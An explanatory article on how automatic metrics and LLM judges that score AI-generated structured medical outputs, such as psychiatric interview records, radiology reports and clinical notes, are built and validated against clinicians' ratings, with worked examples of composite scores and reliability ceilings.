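# Validating automatic metrics for LLM-generated structured medical outputs against clinician judgement

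## What are structured medical outputs, and what does it mean to validate their scores?

A structured medical output is a computer-generated clinical document made up of defined parts, such as fields on a form, findings with attributes, items in a list or nodes in a graph. The program that generates it is usually a large language model (LLM), which learns from very large collections of text and writes text in reply to instructions. The established way to judge the quality of these documents is to ask clinicians to rate them, but this is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly compute a score automatically. Validating such a score means gathering evidence that it can replace clinicians' ratings for a particular purpose.

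### A small psychiatric record

Suppose a chatbot interviews a 34-year-old warehouse worker and then fills in nine fields. The patient is fictional. The fields and their permitted values are shortened from the scheme that Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) built in *PSYCHE* to test chatbots that conduct psychiatric interviews.

| Group | Element | Correct value | Chatbot's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety risks | Suicidal ideation | High | Moderate |
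| Safety risks | Suicidal plan | Present | Present |
| Safety risks | Homicide risk | Low | Low |
| Observed behaviour | Mood | Depressed | Depressed |
| Observed behaviour | Amount of speech | Decreased | Decreased |
| Observed behaviour | Insight into the illness | Blames outside events | Blames outside events |
| Patient-reported history | Main symptom | Persistent sadness | Persistent sadness |
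| Patient-reported history | Duration | 16 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Patient-reported history | Main stressor | Work | Work |

Each row is an element, a part of the output that a rater can score separately. The safety risks help determine whether someone has to intervene immediately. The observed behaviour comes from the mental status examination, psychiatry's counterpart to the physical examination. A psychiatrist completes it mostly by watching and listening. The history is what the patient reports when asked.

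The chatbot got eight of the nine elements right, so a plain count of matches gives 0.89. The score would be the same if the chatbot had recorded the suicidal ideation correctly and got the stressor wrong, but few psychiatrists would call those two records equally good. Developers therefore often use a composite score, a weighted sum or average of the element scores. Lee and colleagues multiply safety elements by 5, behaviour by 2 and history by 1, which gives the nine elements a total of 24 points. Understating the suicidal ideation loses five points and lowers the score to 0.79, while a wrong stressor loses one and lowers it to 0.96. It isn't obvious whether such weights also bring the score closer to clinicians' own ratings, so this has to be tested.

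### Other forms

A radiology report can be a list of findings, each with a location and a severity, such as a moderate narrowing in a named coronary artery. The finding, location and severity are separate elements, so a model can get one right and another wrong. A problem list contains a patient's active diagnoses, and the typical mistakes are leaving out a diagnosis and adding one the patient does not have.

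Many clinical notes have fixed sections. In the common SOAP format, these are subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinician measures or sees), assessment and plan. Sections can contradict each other even when each reads well alone. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM-based evaluation in healthcare, describes an experiment by Brake and Schaaf that compared a model writing whole notes with one writing each section independently. Human reviewers found far fewer contradictions about the patient's age, gender and body parts in the whole notes, but the standard automatic metrics scored the two models almost identically.

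Causal graphs are the least familiar form. *InsightFlow* (Gupta, Adhikary and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify each patient's problems, vulnerabilities, triggers and perpetuating habits from transcripts of 46 psychotherapy intake sessions, and these became the graph's nodes. The model then labelled possible causal links between pairs of nodes true or false, and each "true" became an arrow. *DocCHA* (2025) describes a similar graph for online diagnosis, with symptoms, past findings and candidate diagnoses as nodes and arrows for "contributes to" or "comes before". Both nodes and arrows are elements, and there may be no single right graph. In *InsightFlow*, two clinicians' graphs of the same session had an average structural similarity of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's graphs averaged 0.38 against one set of clinicians' graphs and 0.43 against the other.

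### Why developers want automatic scores

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-documented time comparison. Physicians rated LLM-written summaries of patients' records on nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, and took about 10 minutes per summary. An LLM judge, meaning a language model prompted or trained to rate another system's output, completed the same rating form in about 22 seconds for about 5 cents. At those speeds, 200 summaries would take one physician about 33 hours and the judge about 73 minutes. The difference grows if developers repeat the evaluation every time they change a prompt or a model.

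Other tasks take more clinician time. Genovese and colleagues cite a project in which clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 separate statements from hospital summaries against patients' records. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) calls expert review unscalable for continuous quality assurance and proposes that clinicians define the key facts a summary must contain, while a panel of language models votes on whether each fact is there.

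The 22 seconds do not include the time seven physicians spent rating the summaries by hand, and Croxford and colleagues needed those ratings to evaluate their judge. The judge therefore saves time only on later outputs that no clinician rates, and this is useful only if it behaves on those outputs as it did on the rated ones.

People in the field disagree about how far automatic scores should substitute for clinicians' ratings. Substitution means using an automatic score for a decision that used to depend on those ratings. Genovese and colleagues think LLM judges should be "supportive rather than substitutive", while *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that judges handle routine assessment and pass uncertain or high-stakes cases to experts. That division of cases is still partial substitution, since no clinician looks at the routine ones, and it needs its own evidence.

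### References, expert ratings and metrics

An automatic metric is any procedure that scores an output without a clinician rating it. Examples include an LLM judge and a count of matching fields. Many metrics need a reference, which is an answer, report or record to compare the output with. An expert rating is the score a clinician gives the same output.

References and expert ratings are easy to confuse because clinicians often supply both, but they are separate in the psychiatric case. Lee and colleagues generated a patient's record and then had a language model play a patient with that record, so they knew the correct answers before the interview began. That record is the reference, and the automatic score measures how closely the chatbot's version matches it. The expert rating is the score a psychiatrist gave each element after reading the interview and the chatbot's version. To validate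 the automatic score, Lee and colleagues compared it with the expert rating across 20 interviews.

Some metrics work without a reference. For the record summaries, Croxford and colleagues gave their judge the patient's notes, the summary and the rating form. For a second task, problem lists, they also gave it the list of diagnoses that medical annotators had prepared.

### Correlation and agreement

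Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, whatever their absolute levels. Agreement measures how often two raters give the same output the same score or label. Four invented outputs, rated from 1 to 5, show how much the two measures can differ.

| Output | Clinician | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 |

The judge's score goes up by one point whenever the clinician's does, so the correlation is 1, even though the two never give the same score to the same output.

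Real judges show a milder version of this. The best single judge that Croxford and colleagues tested correlated highly with the physicians, but it typically gave the same score as they did or one point more. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to report correlation, agreement and the typical size of the error separately, because each measures something different.

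### Three uses of a score

How much the judge's extra point matters depends on how someone uses the score. Suppose outputs A and B come from one system, C and D come from another, and a hospital requires a score of at least 4 for use.

The extra point does not affect the ranking of the two systems, because clinician and judge both put the second system two points ahead on average. Leniency that depends on who wrote the text would distort the ranking. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, had six language models choose between pairs of German discharge summaries, one written by a human and one by a model, and repeated each comparison with the order reversed. For all six models, when reversing the order changed the choice, it switched to the model-written summary more often than to the human-written one.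 Evidence that a score can rank systems therefore has to include outputs from the kinds of system it will be used to compare. Lee and colleagues' experiment fits this use fairly well. They built four chatbots from two language models and two sets of instructions, and the chatbots with the more detailed instructions consistently received higher scores.

Estimating an error rate is more demanding. Three of the four outputs fall below the minimum on the clinician's scores but only two do on the judge's, so the estimated failure rate drops from 75% to 50% despite the perfect correlation. For this use, a judge may be wrong about individual outputs as long as its mistakes in the two directions roughly cancel, or someone has measured its bias and can correct for it. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) reports relevant evidence for a system that answers patients'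 questions about surgery. The judge put 93.1% of the answers in the same category as the physicians did, and its overall assessment of the system was not systematically more or less favorable than theirs.

Those 7 matter a lot when the score is used to accept or reject a single output. In the invented example, the judge would release output C, which the clinician would have held back, and a good average across other outputs doesn't help that patient. Validating a metric for this use requires measuring the share of unacceptable outputs it catches and the number of false alarms it raises. Pakull and colleagues tested this on letters to cancer patients. Depending on the model and the prompt, judges caught between 13% and 90% of the clinically harmful content. The combination that caught 90% also had the lowest overall agreement with the experts, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is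 what chance would produce. A hospital choosing by overall agreement would have rejected the most sensitive filter in the study, though a filter that raises many false alarms also creates extra work for staff.

### What a validation covers

Researchers often call a metric "validated" as though validity were a lasting property of the metric. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe two philosophical accounts of validity. In the correspondence account, validity is a property of the measuring instrument or its results, for instance because the thing measured causes the reading. In the argument-based account, which comes from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, validity is a property of a particular interpretation or use of the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the accounts as compatible and adopt Kane's for practical work. Researchers following it define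 the inference, specify the conditions under which it would hold, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

Lee and colleagues compared their score with the psychiatrist's only on simulated patients with major depression. Their design gave all of these patients high suicidal ideation, a plan and a past attempt, so a chatbot that recorded "high" for everybody would have earned full marks on suicidal ideation. The comparison therefore gives some evidence about ranking chatbots that interview severely depressed patients, but it cannot show how the score behaves for patients at low risk, where chatbots are more likely to overstate the danger than understate it.

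A judge's reliability can also change with the task. When Croxford and colleagues moved their best judge from record summaries to problem lists, its reliability against human raters fell from 0.82 to 0.71, on a statistic where 1 is perfect. The second figure is still respectable, but nobody could have predicted it from the first. Language and setting may also change the result, which is why Pakull and colleagues tie the validity of a decision to whether judge and experts agree "under the conditions of intended use". McKinney and colleagues likewise advise against looking for a single universal metric, and recommend that clinicians review a sample of a judge's assessments, with the agreement between clinicians as the baseline.

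Croxford and colleagues took their record summaries from a single health system and left out psychiatry notes, partly because those notes are sensitive. Before using the 22-second judge on records like the warehouse worker's, a clinic would have to collect psychiatrists' ratings of such records.

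## How do automatic metrics turn a clinical structure into a number?

Most automatic metrics for structured outputs divide the output into elements, give each element a score between 0 and 1, and then combine those scores. The combining step is usually some version of one formula:

composite score = sum of (weight × element score) ÷ sum of weights

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, use a weighted average to score notes that an AI system writes from recorded consultations. Clinicians write a short list of criteria for each case and weight each one. If a note fully meets a criterion with weight 3 and half meets one with weight 1, its score is (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ 4, or about 0.88.

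A plain average is the same formula with equal weights, and it can combine measures that aren't tied to clinical elements. *When Reasoning Hurts* (Faisal, 2026) scored SOAP notes by averaging seven measures of how closely a note's text resembles a reference note. Three of the seven were versions of ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, so the average included word overlap several times. None of the seven measured the assessment or the plan separately, so a note with a wrong plan could get the same score as a note with a wrong history, and a reader could not tell from the score which section was wrong.

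### Fields with fixed values

Exact matching gives a field 1 if its value is correct and 0 otherwise. It suits questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has ever attempted suicide, and anyone can check the result. It works less well for quantities. If the correct duration of a symptom is 16 weeks, answers of 15 weeks and 2 weeks both score 0. The result also depends on how the developers standardised the values. Lee and colleagues record any duration above 24 weeks as 24, so a patient who has been ill for six months and one who has been ill for six years have the same correct answer.

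Radiology reports are mostly free text, so a program has to assign labels to them before it can match anything. *RadEval* (2025) describes one common labeller with 14 disease categories and a newer one with 55. Metrics based on these labellers compare the generated report's labels with the reference report's. A report that puts a finding on the wrong side of the chest can still get a perfect score, because the labels record only whether a finding is present or absent. Findings outside the labeller's list don't affect the score.

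Partial credit helps when the possible categories have a natural order. The developer numbers them and lowers the score the further an answer is from the correct one. For mood, Lee and colleagues use a scale from depressed (1) through dysphoric, euthymic (normal) and elated to euphoric (5). An answer one step from the correct one scores 0.5, and any answer further away scores 0. Irritable mood is also numbered 5, because irritability and euphoria can both occur in a manic episode, so a chatbot that confuses the two still gets full credit.

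Such a scale penalises all confusions between neighbouring categories equally. Recording a depressed patient as dysphoric loses half a mark, and so does recording a patient with normal mood as elated. The second mistake might suggest mania in someone who does not have it, while the first only misstates how low the mood is.

### Items that a language model scores

Neither method works for open questions, such as what triggered the illness, because correct answers can be worded completely differently. For these, Lee and colleagues use an LLM judge called G-Eval, which is given the correct value and the chatbot's answer and returns a score between 0 and 1. It can treat "feeling down all the time" as close in meaning to "persistent sadness", which exact matching would mark wrong. But the difference between a 0.6 and a 0.7 is hard to define, and another model might score the same answer differently.

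Shah and colleagues also have a language model score each criterion from 0 to 1, but they test every clinician's list of criteria before using it. The clinician first picks the best and worst of several notes for the same case. The model then scores both notes three times against the criteria, and the list passes only if the best note's lowest score is above the worst note's highest. Of 5,797 lists, 3,060 passed. Scores from the accepted lists were very stable, with a median difference of zero between repeated runs, but a model can make the same mistake every time.

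### Building the PSYCHE score

The PSYCHE score combines all three methods. Someone testing a chatbot chooses a diagnosis, an age and a sex. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then fills in a patient profile, writes a matching life history, and describes how the patient behaves and speaks. Lee and colleagues manually set the high suicide risk of depressed patients, because GPT-4o tended to choose low or moderate risk.

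GPT-4o also plays the patient. It receives the whole record, but with instructions to use casual, vague language and to answer in about one to three words if the patient's speech is decreased. After the interview, the chatbot under test answers one question per element, such as "What is the patient's Mood?", without access to the record. The score excludes the life history.

The published rubric lists 25 elements:

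| Group | Weight of each element | Exact match | Ordered categories | G-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety risks | 5 | Suicidal plan, suicidal attempt | Suicidal ideation, self-mutilating behaviour risk, homicide risk | None |
| Behaviour | 2 | Spontaneity, social judgement, reliability | Mood, verbal productivity, insight | Affect, perception, thought process, thought content |
| Patient-reported history | 1 | Symptom length | None | Chief complaint, symptom name, alleviating factor, exacerbating factor, triggering factor, stressor, family diagnoses, family substance use, current family structure |

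A perfect record earns 55 points. The five safety elements account for 25 of them, and the elements that a language model scores account for 17.

The ordered safety elements have a stricter rule than mood does. The chatbot earns 0.5 if it rates a risk one level too high, and 0 if it rates the risk two levels too high or underestimates it at all.

Suppose a second chatbot interviews the warehouse worker from the earlier example. To keep the arithmetic short, the table uses eight of the 25 elements. The two G-Eval scores are invented, and the other scores follow from the rubric.

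| Element | Correct value | Chatbot's answer | Element score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | High | Moderate | 0 (underestimate) | 5 | 0 |
| Suicidal plan | Present | Present | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Homicide risk | Low | Moderate | 0.5 (one level too high) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Mood | Depressed | Dysphoric | 0.5 (one step away) | 2 | 1 |
| Verbal productivity | Decreased | Decreased | 1 | 2 | 2 |
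| Affect | Restricted | Restricted and anxious | 0.8 (G-Eval) | 2 | 1.6 |
| Symptom length | 16 weeks | 12 weeks | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stressor | Work | Work | 1 (G-Eval) | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 23 | 13.1 |

The composite is 13.1 ÷ 23, or 0.57. Lee and colleagues describe their score as a weighted sum. Dividing this sum by the total weight puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 and does not change the ranking of chatbots, because every record has the same elements.

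Lee and colleagues intended the weights to prevent any chatbot from being rated superior without adequately assessing the safety risks. The formula doesn't quite guarantee this, because a weighted sum lets good answers make up for bad ones. On the full rubric, a chatbot that gets everything right except suicidal ideation still earns 50 of the 55 points, or 0.91. Guaranteeing it would require a separate rule, such as one that fails any record with an understated safety risk.

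Some of the scoring rules were never used in the comparison with a psychiatrist. Suicidal ideation was fixed at high, so no chatbot could receive the half mark for overestimating it, and homicide risk was fixed at low, so no chatbot could underestimate it.

The score also relies on the simulated patient conveying what is in the record. Ten psychiatrists tested this by interviewing simulated patients covering seven disorders. On average, 93% of them judged that the patient showed a given element appropriately. But none judged that the patient with bipolar disorder appropriately showed a high homicide risk, possibly because GPT-4o's content policies prevented the model from expressing it. A chatbot that recorded "low" after such an interview would lose all five points, even though the patient had given it little reason to record a higher risk.

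### Findings in free text

A psychiatric form has a fixed set of fields. A radiology report can have any number of findings, so a metric has to handle both findings that are missing and findings that should not be there. Precision is the share of findings in the generated report that also appear in the reference. Recall is the share of findings in the reference that also appear in the generated report. The F1 score combines them:

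F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reference has four findings and the generated report has five, three of which match, precision is 0.60 (3/5), recall is 0.75 (3/4) and F1 is 0.67. A report cannot get a high F1 by listing every possible disease, which would make precision very low, or by mentioning only the one obvious finding, which would make recall very low.

RadGraph F1, one of the most common radiology metrics, applies this formula to small graphs. A language model trained on radiologists' annotations identifies the entities in each report. According to *Toward expanding the scope of radiology report summarization to multiple anatomies* (2022), an entity is either a body part or an observation, and each observation is definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. The model also identifies relations between entities, such as an observation being located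 at a body part. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes the final score as the average of two F1s, one for matching entities and one for matching relations.

A reference report might read "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and a pneumothorax is air in the same space. A plausible graph has five entities (small, left, pleural, effusion and an absent pneumothorax) and three relations (small modifies effusion, left modifies pleural, and the effusion is located at the pleura). Of two generated reports, Report A replaces "left" with "right", and Report B replaces it with "left-sided", which means the same as the reference.

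If the program treats "left-sided" as a single entity, both reports lose one entity and the relation attached to it. Each has an entity F1 of 0.80 and a relation F1 of 0.67, so both score 0.73, even though one contains a dangerous mistake and the other a harmless rewording.

Errors in building the graphs add to this. *RadGraph* (2021) reports that the program's own F1 on two collections of chest X-ray reports was 0.94 and 0.91 for entities but only 0.82 and 0.73 for relations. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* argues that such errors keep the score of even a perfectly faithful report well below 1. This is plausible for a faithful report in different words, but a word-for-word copy should still score 1 because the program would make the same mistakes in both texts. The same paper gives published scores of roughly 0.15 to 0.49 for current chest X-ray systems, so a score of 0.25 is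 fairly ordinary. It does not mean that a quarter of the findings are right.

### Counting errors

GREEN tries to count clinical mistakes directly. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a fairly small language model on 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports in which GPT-4 had marked the errors. The model compares a generated report with a reference and looks for six kinds of error:

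- a false finding
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that is not in the reference
- a missing comparison with an earlier scan

It also decides whether each error is clinically significant. Only the significant ones enter the score:

GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

If no findings match, the score is 0. Report B has two matched findings and no errors, so it should score 1. If the model counts the wrong side in Report A as one location error, the score is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.50. If it counts a missing effusion on the left and a false one on the right, the score is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 0.33. GREEN's counts were also least like the experts' for location errors. Its average distance from the mean expert count was 0.21 location errors per report, while the six radiologists' own distances ranged from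 0.13 to 0.16.

Every significant error has the same weight in this formula, so a missed tumour counts as much as a misjudged severity. The score also depends on the number of matched findings. A report with one significant error scores 0.50 if it has one matched finding and 0.90 if it has nine. A long report with many correct normal findings can therefore score high despite a serious error.

*RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores abnormal findings separately from normal ones. A language model rewrites both reports as short sentences with one finding each and pairs the sentences that match. Two sentences that cannot both be true, such as "effusion" and "no effusion", get no credit however similar they look. A vaguer match gets partial credit, such as a third of a point for "left lung nodule" when the reference has "left upper-lobe nodule", and missing details such as size reduce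 the credit further. Ordinary code then calculates an F1 for abnormal findings and another for normal findings, and combines them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

On this method, report A gets 0 for its abnormal finding and 1 for the correct statement about the pneumothorax, which gives 0.10 overall.

| Metric | Report A: wrong side | Report B: harmless rewording |
|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
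| GREEN | 0.33 or 0.50 | 1.00 |
| RadSEM | 0.10 | 1.00 |

These calculations follow the published rules and assume that the language models in GREEN and RadSEM perform their steps correctly. Yang and colleagues tested RadSEM on 599 reports that they had rewritten once with synonyms and once with opposites, and it scored the synonym version higher in 597 cases. That is strong evidence that RadSEM handles contradictions, but the test did not measure whether a radiologist would choose 0.9 and 0.1 as the weights. RadSEM also removes comparisons with earlier scans before scoring, so it cannot detect a report that wrongly describes a pneumonia as worse than last week, an error GREEN is more likely to catch.

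GREEN performs worse in tests on larger sets of reports than in the toy example. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make either a clinically harmful or a harmless change to a report, and clinicians checked the resulting 400 pairs. On a scale from 0 to 100, RadGraph F1 averaged 81.4 after harmful changes and 58.6 after harmless ones, although harmful changes should score lower. GREEN's averages were nearly equal, at 74.3 and 74.8. These results are partly due to the study's design, because Li and colleagues deliberately cut the text around the harmless changes, so each one made up a larger share of its report and could lower the score more.

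*CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by inserting errors into complete chest CT reports. A single error lowered GREEN by 0.08 and RadGraph F1 by 0.09, and multiple errors lowered them by 0.61 and 0.40. BERTScore, a general measure of similarity in meaning, fell by only about 0.02 even with multiple errors, so it is poorly suited to catching factual mistakes. The researchers also asked a language model to rephrase generated reports without changing their clinical content. RadGraph F1 changed by between −42% and +69%, depending on which system had written the reports, while GREEN was among the two most stable metrics. The language model's edits were not independently checked, so some may have changed the reports' meaning.

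Developers often report both metrics, as *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) does, which is sensible because the two have different weaknesses. But both still measure agreement with a reference report, and *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) points out that reference reports can contain errors or leave out relevant findings. A system that correctly reports a nodule the radiologist overlooked would lose points for it. *RadRef* (2026) proposes a metric that needs no reference report and relies on a model's reading of the image, but this metric does not score the side, severity or change over time of a finding.

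### Similarity between graphs

Comparing diagnostic graphs involves another choice, which is whether to measure similarity in content or in form. This choice matters in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026), where five language models each explained their diagnoses of 50 published cases under three sets of instructions. GPT-5.4 then converted the 750 explanations into graphs. The nodes include clinical features, diagnoses and qualifiers such as "acute-onset". The arrows show how nodes are related, for example that a feature supports a diagnosis or counts against it.

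Patel compared graphs using five components to test whether a model reasons in similar ways about similar cases. Three measure content by dividing the number of labels that appear in both graphs by the number that appear in either. The other two measure form. Motif similarity compares how often each type of link occurs, such as "feature supports diagnosis", regardless of which feature and diagnosis are involved. Reasoning depth compares the share of arrows that distinguish one diagnosis from another. The table gives the results for one of the three sets of instructions. Related cases are different cases from the same clinical group.

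| Component | Weight | Related cases | Unrelated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif similarity | 0.35 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Diagnosis overlap | 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Feature overlap | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Qualifier overlap | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Reasoning depth | 0.10 | 0.976 | 0.977 |
| Composite | | 0.456 | 0.458 |

Motif similarity was slightly higher for unrelated cases than for related ones. A graph about kidney failure and a graph about a skin disease can match almost perfectly if both consist mainly of features that support diagnoses.

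This carries over to the composite. For related cases, motif similarity contributes 0.35 × 0.875, or 0.306, and reasoning depth contributes 0.098. Together they supply about 89% of the composite with 45% of the weight. Diagnoses and features also have 45% of the weight, but they supply about 0.3%. Nearly all of the rest comes from pairs with no qualifiers in either graph, about half of the total, because the composite counted two empty sets as a perfect match. The table's qualifier row counts these pairs as zero, so the table's components do not add up to the composite.

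A large constant contribution makes the absolute score misleading, although adding the same amount to every score changes neither the ranking nor the correlation with clinicians' ratings. A similarity of 0.456 looks moderate, for example, but graphs with randomly shuffled labels averaged 0.466. A large constant also means that small, irrelevant differences can decide the ranking. Patel's composites clustered around two values, about 0.41 and 0.51, separated mainly by whether both graphs happened to lack qualifiers.

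The composite does respond to shared content, since pairs of graphs that GPT-5.4 extracted from the same explanation had an average similarity of 0.825. Different patients can be expected to share few exact labels, even when their diseases are related, but allowing for synonyms raised the feature overlap only from 0.002 to 0.003. Patel had no graphs from clinicians to compare with, so the study cannot show how well any of these components would track expert ratings.

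Developers who score generated graphs against references can run a simple check by scoring each graph again against the reference for an unrelated patient. If the score hardly falls, most of it comes from the graph's general form rather than the patient's condition.

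## How reliable are the clinicians' ratings used as the standard?

Clinicians who rate the same output often give it different scores, which limits how closely any metric can match them. They disagree even on yes-or-no questions. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, physicians decided whether a chatbot's answer met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, although most cases had only two raters.

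Little of this disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Consistent differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in decisions, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

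### How noise lowers a correlation

The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the outputs, as opposed to noise. If two clinicians are equally reliable and make their mistakes independently, the correlation between their ratings estimates the reliability of either one. Noise in the ratings or in the metric pulls the correlation between them towards zero. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much:

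observed correlation = true correlation × √(metric reliability × rating reliability)

The true correlation is the correlation we would see if neither set of scores contained noise. Suppose an LLM judge tracks quality perfectly apart from small variations between runs, so that its true correlation is 1 and its reliability is 0.9. If the clinician's reliability is 0.6, the expected correlation is √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.73. A judge with the same reliability but a true correlation of 0.9 would have an expected correlation of about 0.66. With only a few dozen outputs, chance could easily hide or reverse that difference, so a developer could not tell which judge was better.

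Averaging several clinicians' ratings helps, because their independent mistakes partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k equally reliable raters:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater. Three clinicians with a reliability of 0.6 each have a joint reliability of 1.8 ÷ 2.2, or 0.82, which raises the ceiling to about 0.86.

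| Clinicians averaged | Reliability of the average | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Most of the gain comes from adding the second and third clinicians. Adding more clinicians cannot raise the ceiling above 0.95, because the judge's own noise remains.

Researchers can also use Spearman's formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. An observed 0.60 in the one-clinician example becomes 0.60 ÷ 0.73, or about 0.82. This is risky in small studies, where the reliabilities are rough estimates. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* describes a simulation from psychology in which the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. Reporting the observed correlation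 alongside the ceiling is safer.

*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) shows how to use individual ratings to estimate the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, even when some items have more ratings than others. The method needs at least 50 items with three ratings each. Lee and colleagues' comparison of the PSYCHE score with one psychiatrist on 20 interviews has too few of both. Cumlin tested a program that predicts how people rate the quality of recorded speech. Its correlation with listeners was 0.87 on all the recordings and 0.62 on the clean ones. Part of that drop came from the ratings rather than the program, because the maximum possible correlation also fell, from 0.95 to 0.82.

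An automatic metric can agree with a clinician more often than two clinicians agree with each other. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test of medical language models, incorrectly describes the agreement between two physicians as the "theoretical upper bound" for its automatic grader. If two physicians each give the right yes-or-no answer 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree with each other 82% of the time, but a perfect grader agrees with each of them 90% of the time.

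Comparing a metric with the average of many raters can mislead in a similar way. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used the average of 80 raters to judge the fluency of language learners. A perfect scorer could reach a correlation of about 0.99 with that average, while a single trained rater reached 0.62. A scorer at 0.70 would therefore beat a typical rater but still fall far short of the best possible result. A fair test compares the metric with how well one person agrees with the others' pooled score. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) used this test on summaries of computer code and found that a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo fell significantly below the human baseline on every criterion.

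### Better notes, weaker agreement

Shah and colleagues' study of case-specific criteria shows that reliability also depends on the outputs. The study used 823 segments of clinical encounters, most of them real. For each segment, two clinicians independently read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five AI-written notes, and each wrote a list of criteria. They could start from a blank page or a pre-filled draft, and reported spending a median of 18 minutes per case. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a third list for each case from the same transcript and history.

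Shah and colleagues then tested seven successive versions of the note-writing system. Each version produced 10 notes per case, and a language model scored every note against all three lists, which gave three rankings of the same 10 notes. Kendall's tau for two rankings is the share of note pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.40 means two lists put 70% of the pairs in the same order.

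| System versions | Median score of the notes | Tau, clinician and clinician | Tau, clinician and o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 83–84% | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| 5 to 7 | 94–95% | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

With the later versions, o3's lists agreed with a clinician's list at least as well as the two clinicians' lists agreed with each other, partly because the clinicians' agreement had fallen. The notes had improved so much that at least a quarter of the scores were 100%, and notes with nearly equal scores are hard to rank. Shah and colleagues call this ceiling compression.

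Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between notes. Suppose those differences contribute 6 units of variance to a clinician's ratings and noise contributes 4, so the reliability is 0.60. If better software halves the variance from real differences to 3 units, the reliability falls to 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43, even though the clinician is just as careful as before. Statisticians call this range restriction, and *Typology of Deflation-Corrected Estimators of Reliability* traces its discovery to Karl Pearson.

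Compression does not explain why agreement between clinicians' lists and o3's rose slightly over the same period. Shah and colleagues attribute the rise to better lists from o3, but o3 wrote only one list per case, so apparently the notes changed instead. The later notes may have differed mainly in qualities that both kinds of list cover, such as completeness, which every list had to include.

The clinicians also never scored these notes themselves. A language model applied all three lists, so tau measures whether the same notes score well on each list. Any bias in that model affects all three rankings. Shah and colleagues accordingly describe the result as "a statement about ranking behavior, not clinical equivalence".

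The choice of systems has the same effect as the quality of the notes. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which examined tests of long AI-written answers, found that agreement between people and a model fell when the comparison included only the best systems and rose when it included only the most distinct ones. A developer can therefore make a metric look better by adding an obviously poor system. A correlation that depends on such a system is of little use to a hospital choosing between two good ones.

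### When several answers are acceptable

The formulas above treat disagreement as noise around one right answer, but some clinical tasks have several right answers, such as drawing the causal graphs in InsightFlow. Gupta and colleagues split their 46 psychotherapy sessions into two groups of 23, and two clinicians independently drew a graph for each session. The table gives the average structural similarity between graphs of the same session.

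| Sessions | Clinician A and clinician B | Model and clinician A | Model and clinician B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Group 2 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

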